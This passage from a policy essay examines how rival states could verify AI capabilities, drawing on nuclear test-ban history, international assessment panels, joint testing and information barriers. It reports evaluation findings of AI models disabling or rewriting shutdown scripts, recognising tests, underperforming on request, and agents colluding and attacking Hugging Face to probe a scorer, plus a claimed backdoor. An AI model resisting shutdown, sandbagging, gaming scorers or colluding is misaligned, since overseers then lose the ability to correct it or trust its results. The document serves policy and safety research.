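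CAISI's political position is also weak. In April 2026, the White House forced out the agency's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. A rival would notice that the government can stop CAISI from publishing its results.

The order, signed on 2 June, creates a separate process for cyber capabilities. Security agencies, working with CAISI, are to draw up a classified benchmark for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models", and developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Keeping the benchmark secret is sensible because publishing it might reveal what American cyber forces can do. But Beijing can't agree to act on a threshold it isn't allowed to see, so Washington's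 most authoritative measurement would be useless as jointly accepted evidence.

China divides responsibility differently. The Cyberspace Administration has real power over public AI services, but it focuses mainly on content, algorithms and data. The ministries for industry, science and planning each handle part of AI policy. The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad but lacks both the technical staff to assess a model and the rank to direct the other agencies.

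The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions. Several members test models, but the association itself doesn't, so it is less of a counterpart to CAISI than it appears from outside. One member, Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. The framework shows that China has people who could discuss thresholds and tests with CAISI, but neither the laboratory nor Concordia AI can commit the Chinese government to anything. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has the further problem of being on a US trade blacklist.

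Asia Society's main evidence that this matters is the official AI dialogue held in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and security officials ran it without the backing of an institution that had both technical skill and authority, and the channel did not continue after the US administration changed. This is only one case, and the new administration might also have dropped a channel with better technical staff. Asia Society treats distrust as the more fundamental problem and uses weak institutions to explain why moments of political will achieve little.

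Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees the same gap in both countries. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) proposes starting with two modest steps. The countries would designate emergency contacts, so that each side would at least know whom to call, and set up a technical working group that meets regularly.

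### Outside evaluators

Private evaluators could supply some of the missing expertise. In China, two published assessments of DeepSeek models in late 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua, took no money from DeepSeek and used only its public service. DeepSeek commissioned the other assessment, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI fixed its fee in advance, designed and ran the tests itself, and gave DeepSeek no power to review or veto the findings.

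Fangcun found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests that warned of an imminent shutdown, but in only 2% when it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without external safeguards and 12% with them. Both groups warned that the models often seemed to recognise the tests. An evaluator under Chinese jurisdiction can evidently publish unwelcome results about a Chinese company, but these cases don't show what would happen if a result triggered foreign inspections.

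Concordia AI also found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the leading models in all five areas it tested. This broadly matches CAISI's finding that an earlier version was behind the leading American models. It is encouraging that evaluators on opposite sides reached similar conclusions, but neither side had much reason to dispute them. DeepSeek benefits from a finding that its model is less dangerous, and US officials like to hear that China is behind. A result that required one state to accept inspections would be a much harder test of whether the two sides can agree.

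Both Chinese groups worked through DeepSeek's interface, so they saw much less than METR did inside Anthropic. American companies have promised more access of the kind METR had. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting the resident outsiders, or *embedded evaluators*, that Amodei had proposed. OpenAI pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Embedding would address several weaknesses of ordinary tests, because an evaluator present during training can learn about unreleased checkpoints, see how the developer instructs its models and notice if someone trains one to do badly on a test.

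The White House accord of 29 September is looser, and it is voluntary. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it, and it provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The auditor might only check whether a company follows its own rules, and B would learn little from that about what the company's models can do.

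Outsiders can also investigate accidents. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. A capability score would not have revealed any of this. But a foreign government would want to know who supplied the records and how METR could be sure it had seen all the relevant ones.

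### Trusted in one capital

METR and Concordia AI both took care to be independent of the developers they assessed. But a rival state worries less about an evaluator's contract with the developer than about what the evaluator's own government could make it say or leave out. METR is in California and depends on American companies for access, and Concordia AI and Fangcun are under Chinese law.

Each side also has reasons for suspicion. Asia Society notes that US laboratories' close cooperation with security agencies strengthens Beijing's impression that the laboratories are part of the national-security state. When Chinese researchers reply that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, officials in Washington may take this as a request for American technology. Access that makes an American evaluator credible at home, such as a security clearance or a desk at Anthropic, makes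 the evaluator look to Beijing like part of the US government.

The suspicion can extend to the tests themselves. A report from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warns that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". This could well be true, since GPT-6 Astra can underperform on request. But a government that assumes this will learn little from a reassuring result, whoever produces it. Similarly, Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which the Chinese company Alibaba banned the model internally. Americans had about as much reason to accept that finding as the Chinese had to accept Lutnick's.

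Governments don't always follow the evaluators they trust. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet many people in Washington still describe China as catching up or even winning. Qian attributes this to anxiety about losing a race, which leads people to pick out evidence that confirms their fear. If so, that is another reason to have the test result itself trigger changes in verification.

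### An international agency

If an international body did the measuring, neither rival would have to measure the other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new agency would set standards for advanced AI, monitor and inspect projects, and spread the benefits of the technology. Belfield expects it to grow gradually. National safety institutes would first test new models, then share methods through their existing network and agree on standards at AI summits. Monitoring of companies' compliance would come next, followed by trial inspections of data centres.

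Belfield answers three common criticisms. The first is that states don't agree on how dangerous AI is. He replies that independent tests will supply the evidence. This works for states that are merely unsure, but rivals who distrust the testers will also distrust their findings. The second criticism is that inspectors can't weigh software as they weigh plutonium. He answers that training needs enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of power, though he admits that large gains in algorithms or distributed training would weaken his case. The third is that the nuclear agency has failed. He points out that most assessments judge it a success, and that 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to it.

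Secrecy is a more serious objection. The agency would need the kind of access METR had at Anthropic, and some of its inspectors would come from rival countries. Belfield accepts that finding procedures that don't leak information would take research and pilot projects. Anthropic would be unlikely to give an international staff the material it cut from METR's public report until such procedures had been shown to work.

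The agency would also struggle to hire. According to Asia Society, the deepest expertise is in small teams at the leading companies. If the agency recruited from those teams, a suspicious state could describe the recruits as agents of a company or its government. Even within a single country, Burns lost his job at CAISI over his past at Anthropic.

The hardest question is who would control the agency. Belfield wants to build it from a network made up of the United States and ten of its friends and allies, including the EU. China is not a member, so it would be joining a body whose methods its rival's partners had already written, which is the position Cai Cuihong said it would refuse. Belfield would also build on American export controls by making access to advanced chips conditional on an approved system of regulation, so Beijing could easily see the agency as a means of enforcing those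 controls. China has meanwhile launched its own World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xiao reports that some people in Washington see it as a response to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains.

A more limited agency might be easier to accept. Belfield describes an earlier proposal, by Trager and colleagues, for a body that would certify national systems of regulation instead of monitoring companies directly. It would need fewer experts and access to fewer secrets. But B would again be relying on A's institute, with only an outside certificate that the institute does its job properly. The agency could also do its own testing with equal numbers of staff from A and B. Neither state would control it, but each would have to assume that the other's staff reported home, so the states would still need to limit what any one inspector could see or take away.

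## Shared scientific assessments

Scientists from rival states can also work together without inspecting anything. In a *shared assessment*, experts whom several governments accept review the existing evidence together and set out what they think it shows. This is cheaper than making a new measurement and exposes no secrets, because the experts use only information that has already been released. For the same reason, B can learn little from it about models that A's developers keep private.

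### The 1958 Conference of Experts

During the Cold War, the superpowers tried to base a nuclear test ban on a shared scientific assessment. The United States wanted to know that a ban could be policed before negotiating one, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958, President Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that the Soviets thought the studies were a formality before an inevitable treaty, whereas the Americans thought they would show whether a treaty was possible.

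The scientists met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, describes a single Western team, from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, facing delegations from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania. They soon agreed that sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris would reveal tests in the air, and that sound waves would reveal tests in the ocean. Underground tests were much harder to identify, because only seismic waves escape and earthquakes produce those too. The only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was the direction of the ground's "first motion". An explosion pushes outward, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while in an earthquake it should first move down at some stations.

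The scientists had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the American Rainier test of September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). They had to work out from this one test how many control posts the world needed.

| Proposal | Control posts | What the system was meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | Hear tests in the atmosphere, with existing earthquake stations covering underground tests |
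| American | About 650 | Identify 90% of underground events of 1 kiloton or more |
| British | 160–170 on land and 10 on ships | Identify 90% of underground events of 5 kilotons or more, and a few of 1 kiloton |

Both sides accepted a system based on the British proposal. The Soviets estimated that it would leave 20 earthquakes a year that could not be distinguished from 5-kiloton explosions, while the Americans estimated 100. Inspectors would have to visit the site of each suspicious event and search 40 to 80 square miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*.

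The scientists at the conference agreed on how to measure, but not on what anyone would have to do in response to a measurement. They did not settle who would send the inspectors. The West wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

### How the agreement came apart

In October 1958, the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada. On 5 January 1959, less than five months after the conference ended, the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the new data were discouraging. The agreed system would reach 90% only for explosions of about 20 kilotons, and keeping the limit at 5 kilotons would take many more stations. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, soon raised the estimate of earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions from 20–100 a year to 700–3,000.

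Albert Latter, a physicist at the American research organisation RAND, had meanwhile described a way to cheat. If a nuclear bomb went off in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of deforming permanently, and the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted an agreement was spending money on ways to evade it.

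The scientists met again in November and December 1959. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, uses the verbatim records to show that they disagreed about the seismographs, the theory of muffled explosions and which data to count. They even had different formulas for the seismic magnitude $M$ of an explosion with a yield of $Y$ kilotons:

$$M_{\text{US}} = 3.65 + \log_{10} Y, \qquad M_{\text{Soviet}} = 4.2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} Y.$$

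The formulas differ by only about 0.1 at 20 kilotons but by 0.55 at 1 kiloton, which matters a great deal because weak earthquakes are so common. The Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year larger than a 1-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets' final figure was 3,000. Much of the difference came from data the Soviets left out, including readings from the smaller explosions and from stations at distances where they considered the signals unreliable.

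Every scientist whose position Barth could establish sided with his own country. Even Hans Bethe, a prominent American supporter of arms control, helped present the theory of muffled explosions. Yet Barth finds no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had instructions to emphasise disagreement. The data were uncertain enough for honest people to reach the conclusion their government preferred. The talks ended without a joint finding, and the test ban treaty of 1963 did not cover underground explosions.

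The American estimates were far too pessimistic. Romney had expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China to be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s the number was about zero. By the late 1960s, seismologists could already monitor underground tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. The dispute over inspections might have prevented a full ban anyway, but poor early data gave the ban's opponents a strong argument.

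An agreed threshold could also have restricted the two sides unequally. In early 1960, the American and Soviet governments proposed to ban underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which American experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. That magnitude was later found to correspond to about 10 kilotons at the Nevada test site and only 2.5 at the main site the Soviets went on to use, so the limit would have allowed the United States tests four times as large. A capability threshold for adjusting AI verification could have the same fault if the test software suited one country's models better than the other's.

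### Twenty years of practice

In July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design a monitoring system rather than rule on whether a test ban could be verified. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian member of the group, credits the idea to two young Swedish researchers who had concluded after a 1973 meeting that occasional gatherings of experts would achieve nothing concrete. The group met regularly and held its 32nd session in the summer of 1991 (Conference on Disarmament, 1991).

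The group specified which stations the system needed, how they should exchange data and how international centres should analyse the results. It then tested the design in three global trials. In 1984, stations mainly sent short summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. In 1991, they also exchanged full recordings, and experimental centres in Australia, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States took part. The third trial, from 1995 to 2000, used a prototype of a permanent data centre. More than 50 countries contributed, and the centre catalogued 99,212 events.

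Negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, during the third trial, and by then they had a working system to write into it. The treaty's seismic network has 170 stations, about as many as the scientists recommended in 1958, and its data centre in Vienna adopted the prototype's software.

The group had several advantages over the 1958 conference. It had time to find and fix errors in its methods, and it practised mostly on natural earthquakes, which no government had any reason to hide. A bad result also did not oblige any state to admit inspectors. The states could therefore discover most of their technical disagreements before these had political consequences.

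The drawback is that the work took two decades. A group for AI would need to produce something useful much sooner, and its subject would change while it worked, whereas earthquakes did not change between 1976 and 1996. Good technical work also didn't guarantee political success. The United States and China signed the 1996 treaty but never ratified it, and it has not entered into force, although its monitoring network is operating.

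### Rules that tighten on evidence

The nearest precedent for an adaptive standard is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 6 requires the parties to review their limits at least every four years, beginning in 1990, using the available science. Expert panels prepare for these reviews by assessing the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals.

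The parties can then use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. They must try to reach consensus, but as a last resort a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. An adjustment binds every party about six months after formal notice, without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

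This let the parties move quickly. The original protocol would have halved developed countries' use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, the parties agreed to end that use almost entirely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Several conditions helped, but most of them don't hold for AI.

| What helped | Ozone | AI |
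|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could measure the problem | Anyone can sample the air | Developers hold most of the evidence |
| No state gained from the harm | A thinner ozone layer protects nobody | A state might gain a military or commercial lead |
| The problem changed slowly | CFCs stay in the air for decades | Test results can be out of date within months |
| Compliance was affordable | Industry found substitutes, and a fund helped poorer countries | A less capable model is a poor substitute for a better one |
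| There were few producers | A small number of chemical companies | A small number of companies, mostly in two countries |

The first condition matters most for verification. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which every country was supposed to have stopped producing, had been rising for several years. In 2019, another team used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, without visiting a factory there. Emissions later fell. Scientists can't detect an unreleased AI model from abroad in this way.

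The protocol also differs from an adaptive standard in two ways. First, the parties, not the panels, decide what to adjust after each report. Second, voting makes sense among nearly 200 parties because a majority can outweigh a reluctant member, but if only A and B have a vote, either can block any change. They could still borrow the regular reviews and the right to adjust limits without ratification.

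### Governments and the wording of science

A government is less likely to dismiss an assessment that it has approved. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) therefore has governments help choose its questions, review its drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for a bloc of developing countries, describes the drawbacks of this process in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A full IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

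The IPCC's approval method would be a poor trigger for changes in verification. If A had to approve the sentence that brought inspectors into its data centres, it could delay or weaken it. The method suits the definition, the test and the pass mark, which A and B have to approve beforehand anyway, but not the result.

### Two assessments of AI

Two international assessments of AI already exist, and neither needs governments to approve its findings. The older is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. The British government commissioned the first edition, Bengio (2025), and agreed to keep providing the report's secretariat until the participants found it a long-term international host.

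The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led a writing team of more than 30 people, and over 100 experts contributed. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The published list of nominators includes China, Britain, India and the European Union, but not the United States. The nominees gave only technical feedback and the writers had full discretion over the content, so having a nominee on the panel doesn't commit Beijing to the findings. Americans and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing took part as individuals. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed drafts.

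The report is meant to help governments with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no policy, but an adaptive standard is one possible answer to the dilemma.

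The United Nations (UN) General Assembly created the other assessment body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Its 40 members, including two from the United States and two from China, serve in a personal capacity. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel worked, but richer countries firmly opposed this. The panel is less independent of industry than of governments, since four members work mainly for large American technology companies.

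The superpowers disagreed about whether the panel should exist in this form. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed its members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists China and Russia among those in favour, along with American allies in Europe and Asia. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) quotes the American representative calling the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". China's representative asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue, which for Beijing means helping developing countries more than measuring frontier models. Members serve in a personal capacity, but governments evidently still consider their nationality. Ukraine,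 which abstained, objected to the Russian member because of his reported links to a state-owned bank.

The panel released its first report on 1 July 2026. China Daily (2026), a state newspaper, repeated the panel's description of the report as an independent assessment that gave governments a shared evidence base. The coverage was friendly, but it did not officially commit China to act on the findings. The United States objected before the panel had written anything, so better science alone is unlikely to resolve its objection.

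On capability testing, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Assuring safety therefore depends largely on developers' goodwill. The panel describes the institutions that should provide independent assessments as "embryonic".

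This finding shouldn't count as separate confirmation of the older report, because the two assessments share authors and evidence. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the older *International AI Safety Report*, which the panel cites as its source for the point about goodwill.

### Why neither could supply the trigger

Suppose A and B agreed that level 2 would begin when the UN panel found that AI capability had passed a given threshold. The panel would depend on published results and whatever else developers chose to disclose. If disclosure could lead to inspections, A's developers would have good reason to disclose less, and the panel has no power to compel disclosure. Using the panel's assessment as a trigger could therefore reduce the evidence available to the panel.

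The panel also seeks "a broad consensus among its members", and no member has to endorse every point. This suits a survey of the field, but a trigger needs a definite answer. For example, the report cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If the trigger were a doubling time below five months, A and B could quote the same sentence and disagree about whether it had been met. If the panel instead had to agree on a single figure that inspections depended on, its American and Chinese members would probably face the same pressures as the seismologists of 1959.

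Annual reports may also be too infrequent. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. In a year, task length would grow eightfold if it doubled every four months, or a little over threefold if it doubled every seven. AI could pass the trigger just after one report, and the states would stay at level 1 until the next appeared. At the inspection rate in the earlier two-level example, a forbidden run at one site would have a 41% chance of going unnoticed for that year. The panel can publish shorter briefs between its annual reports, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that these receive less scientific scrutiny.

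The General Assembly also limited the panel's mandate to the non-military domain, which the members interpret as ruling out chemical and biological misuse to the extent that it concerns the military. Rival states would want an adaptive standard largely because of what AI could do for an opponent's armed forces and intelligence services, so the panel can't examine some of the capabilities they fear most. The *International AI Safety Report* has no such restriction in its stated scope, but it too appears yearly, relies on others' evidence and leaves the final wording to its writers.

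### Maintaining the trigger

Assessments can still help by making sure that A and B mean the same thing by a measurement. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 show that this length can be about ten times greater when the required success rate is 50% instead of 80%, so lawyers could dispute the meaning of a treaty that referred only to what AI can "complete". Scientists could agree on the success rate, the type of task and the treatment of cheating long before any result was politically sensitive.

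An expert group could also check each year whether the trigger still measured what the states had intended. It might report that better training methods had made a computing threshold outdated or that a test needed harder tasks, and the states could adopt the correction as an adjustment. A yearly cycle is more tolerable for this job, because the body doing the measuring would report results throughout the year. The Group of Scientific Experts is a better model for such a group than the UN panel, because its members reported to a conference of governments and built and tested the methods they recommended. Only the United States and China would need to take part at first. By the UN panel's count, institutions in those two countries produced 94 of the world's 107 notable AI models in 2025.

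When experts can't agree, they should record why. The failed talks of 1959 ended with one annex of agreed recommendations and three giving the Soviet, British and American views. More data can settle disputes about how many earthquakes occur each year or what magnitude a given explosion produces, and within about a decade it mostly had. An AI group could likewise state which result would show that one side was wrong, such as a model's score on new tasks with ten times the computing budget. A government would then find it harder to defend its scientists' estimate if the result contradicted it.

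## Joint testing by rival states

When existing data can't settle a technical dispute, rival states can collect new data together. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, when each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The experiment is the closest precedent for two rivals testing an AI system together.

### The dispute over 150 kilotons

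In July 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons. Both governments said they would respect the limit from 1976, but the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990. In the meantime, each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic stations thousands of kilometres away.

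The estimates depended on the rock. The old, cold rock under the main Soviet site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves well, while the warmer rock under Nevada absorbs part of them. In the formulas that seismologists later settled on, an explosion of $Y$ kilotons has a magnitude of

$$m_{\text{Nevada}} = 3.92 + 0.81 \log_{10} Y, \qquad m_{\text{Semipalatinsk}} = 4.45 + 0.75 \log_{10} Y.$$

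A 150-kiloton explosion therefore registers about magnitude 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who put the Soviet reading into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons and conclude that the test was far over the treaty's limit. American analysts knew they had to correct for this, but they disagreed about how much. If they subtracted 0.2 from the magnitude when the true correction was 0.4, a legal 150-kiloton test would still look like one of about 260 kilotons. In the mid-1980s, the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests were likely violations. Many seismologists outside government thought those tests looked too large because the correction was too small.

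In the treaty, the two sides had promised to tell each other the geology of their test sites and the yields of some past explosions, which would have determined the correction. But they would exchange these data only on ratification, and Washington wouldn't ratify until it was satisfied that it could verify the limit. A and B could face the same deadlock if they put off joint testing until their agreement was in force.

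### Two explosions, each measured twice

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet explosions on site with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and electrical pulses show how much of it is left at each moment. The faster the cable shortens, the larger the explosion. American officials claimed that this method was accurate to within about 30%, and distant seismic readings only to within a factor of two. The Soviets preferred seismic methods, which did not require foreigners near their weapons.

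The two governments decided to try both methods. On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion called Kearsarge in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one, Shagan, at Semipalatinsk. Each side used its own equipment near the hole and took seismic readings at stations on its own territory. Both explosions had planned yields between 100 and 150 kilotons, close enough to the limit to be informative.

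The seismic and on-site measurements agreed reasonably well. Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström, seismologists at Columbia University, used seismic readings alone to estimate the Soviet explosion at a little over 110 kilotons, close to the on-site figures reported in the press. Having one Soviet explosion of known size also let seismologists check how they had been estimating the size of all the others.

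Negotiators then wrote both methods into a new verification protocol, which Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed in June 1990. The protocol let each side measure the other's larger tests on site or from designated seismic stations inside the other's territory. The US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0 that September, and it entered into force on 11 December.

The experiment settled how to measure an explosion that the host had announced, at a known place, in a specially prepared hole. It did not show that a state couldn't hide a test, and it did not directly settle the old accusations, although the Office of Technology Assessment, a research body of the US Congress, had already concluded in 1988 that the seismic evidence was consistent with Soviet compliance. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty took effect, so American inspectors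 never used their new rights under the ratified treaty to measure a Soviet explosion.

Critics of the Reagan administration suspected, with some reason, that it insisted on CORRTEX to put off a complete test ban. Better seismic calibration might have achieved as much at lower cost. But senators had treated the treaty as unverifiable for years, and none voted against it after Americans had taken their own cables to Semipalatinsk. The vote suggests that having watched the measurement mattered more than a small gain in accuracy.

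### Allies testing together

Governments have tested AI systems together since 2024, but only with friendly ones. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first three exercises were modest.

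| Exercise | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, led by the US, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, false statements about a supplied text, and performance in several languages |
| February 2025, led by Singapore | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Resistance to harmful requests in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts |
| July 2025, led by Singapore and the UK | A mix of open and closed models | Agents' handling of sensitive information and fraud, and their cyber skills |

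The institutes were mainly testing their own methods. In the second exercise, an AI system judged whether each answer was safe and people checked its judgements. Their agreement varied by language. In the third, the participants said they cared more about how to run such tests than about the scores.

The British and American institutes have gone further by testing new models together before their release. Their joint report on OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, shows how two competent teams can reach opposite impressions of the same model. o1 solved 45% of the American team's 40 public cyber challenges, while the best of the older models used for comparison solved 35%. The British team used 47 challenges, many of them private. At the "apprentice" level of difficulty, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%.

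o1 was ten points better than its predecessors in one laboratory and ten points worse in the other. The laboratories may have compared it with different models, and ten points on the American test came to only four tasks. Two allies could publish both figures side by side without resolving the difference, but rivals with inspections at stake would have had to resolve it.

China doesn't belong to the network, and no Chinese institute took part in these exercises, although Mandarin and Cantonese were two of the languages in the second. Working contacts with China are mostly between individuals. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, find that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have written more papers with co-authors in China than in any other foreign country.

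### What a convincing test gives away

The more B sees of a test, the more it can trust the result, but the more it can also learn about its rival's secrets. Scientists ran into this problem in July 1989, when an American group, invited by the Soviet Academy of Sciences, held a radiation detector over a cruise missile on the Soviet warship *Slava*. The detector easily confirmed that the missile carried a nuclear warhead. But the detailed gamma-ray spectrum also contained clues to the warhead's design, so a government that wants to protect its designs can't let a rival take such readings freely.

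An AI test exposes more, and both states reveal something. B could use the model's answers for distillation. If B's experts write a realistic test of whether a model can help design a pathogen or attack a power grid, A can learn from the test what B knows about pathogens and where B thinks power grids are weak. The evaluators also risk revealing their techniques, and a technique that gets more out of a model during a test will also get more out of it afterwards.

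Bucknall and colleagues sort the risks of joint work into four kinds: it might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They single out evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as work that could leak national security information to the other side. They think research on verification mechanisms and on shared protocols may suit rivals best.

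Protocols are comparatively safe for rivals to share. Bucknall and colleagues describe a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Washington benefited from safer Soviet weapons, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about American ones. Rules for how many attempts to allow in a cyber test, or how to count cheating, are similarly harmless to share. But a trigger needs a score on actual tasks. If rivals can safely share only the rules of the test, they need a way to run it without seeing everything in it.

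### A box with two lights

Arms controllers have worked on this problem for decades, because a state that dismantles a warhead wants to prove that the object was a warhead without showing how it works. Their usual answer is an *information barrier*, a device that makes a sensitive measurement internally and displays only an agreed conclusion.

The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, built and tested an information barrier. A detector inside the device recorded gamma rays from a closed container, and simple electronics compared the spectrum with agreed criteria for weapons-grade plutonium. Inspectors saw only a green or red light, not the spectrum. In a full rehearsal in Norway in 2009, Norway played a state with nuclear weapons and Britain played an inspector from a state without them, the reverse of their real roles. Radioactive cobalt replaced plutonium for safety.

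A box with two lights is easy to build but hard for both sides to trust. The host must be certain that it doesn't record or transmit secrets, and the inspector must be certain that the host hasn't rigged the green light to come on regardless. Each side will suspect the box if the other handled it last. Britain and Norway therefore designed it together from cheap, simple parts, so that both could examine the design and build copies, and an inspector could choose at random which copy to use and which to take apart. Similarly, the 1990 nuclear testing protocol required the visiting side to bring two identical sets of measuring equipment. The host chose one for the measurement and kept the other to inspect. The host could also fit the cable with a device that blocked signals unrelated to the yield.

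The principle behind the box carries over to AI better than the box itself. A modern AI processor has tens of billions of transistors, so nobody can take one apart and be sure that it does only what it should. Testing an AI model also takes days of interaction instead of one reading.

### A protocol for an AI test

Suppose state A's newest model is due for a cyber test, and state B will send in inspectors if the model passes the agreed threshold. The two states could proceed as follows.

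1. They agree on the tasks and the scoring before they know which model will face them. If A knows the exact tasks, it can train its model to fail them, and if B writes them alone, A will suspect a trick. Experts from both sides could build a pool of 200 simulated networks and draw ten by lot on the day.

2. A fixes the identity of the model with a cryptographic fingerprint, a commitment like those in the scheme of Harack and colleagues. It is a string of 64 characters that changes completely if anyone changes a single parameter. A hands over the string before the draw, so that it can't substitute a weaker model afterwards. The fingerprint should also cover the harness.

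3. The model runs on equipment that both sides have inspected, in a room without outside connections. Bucknall and colleagues mention a comparable arrangement in the Open Skies Treaty, which allows members to photograph each other's territory from the air. The observed state may examine the aircraft before the flight, or supply its own.

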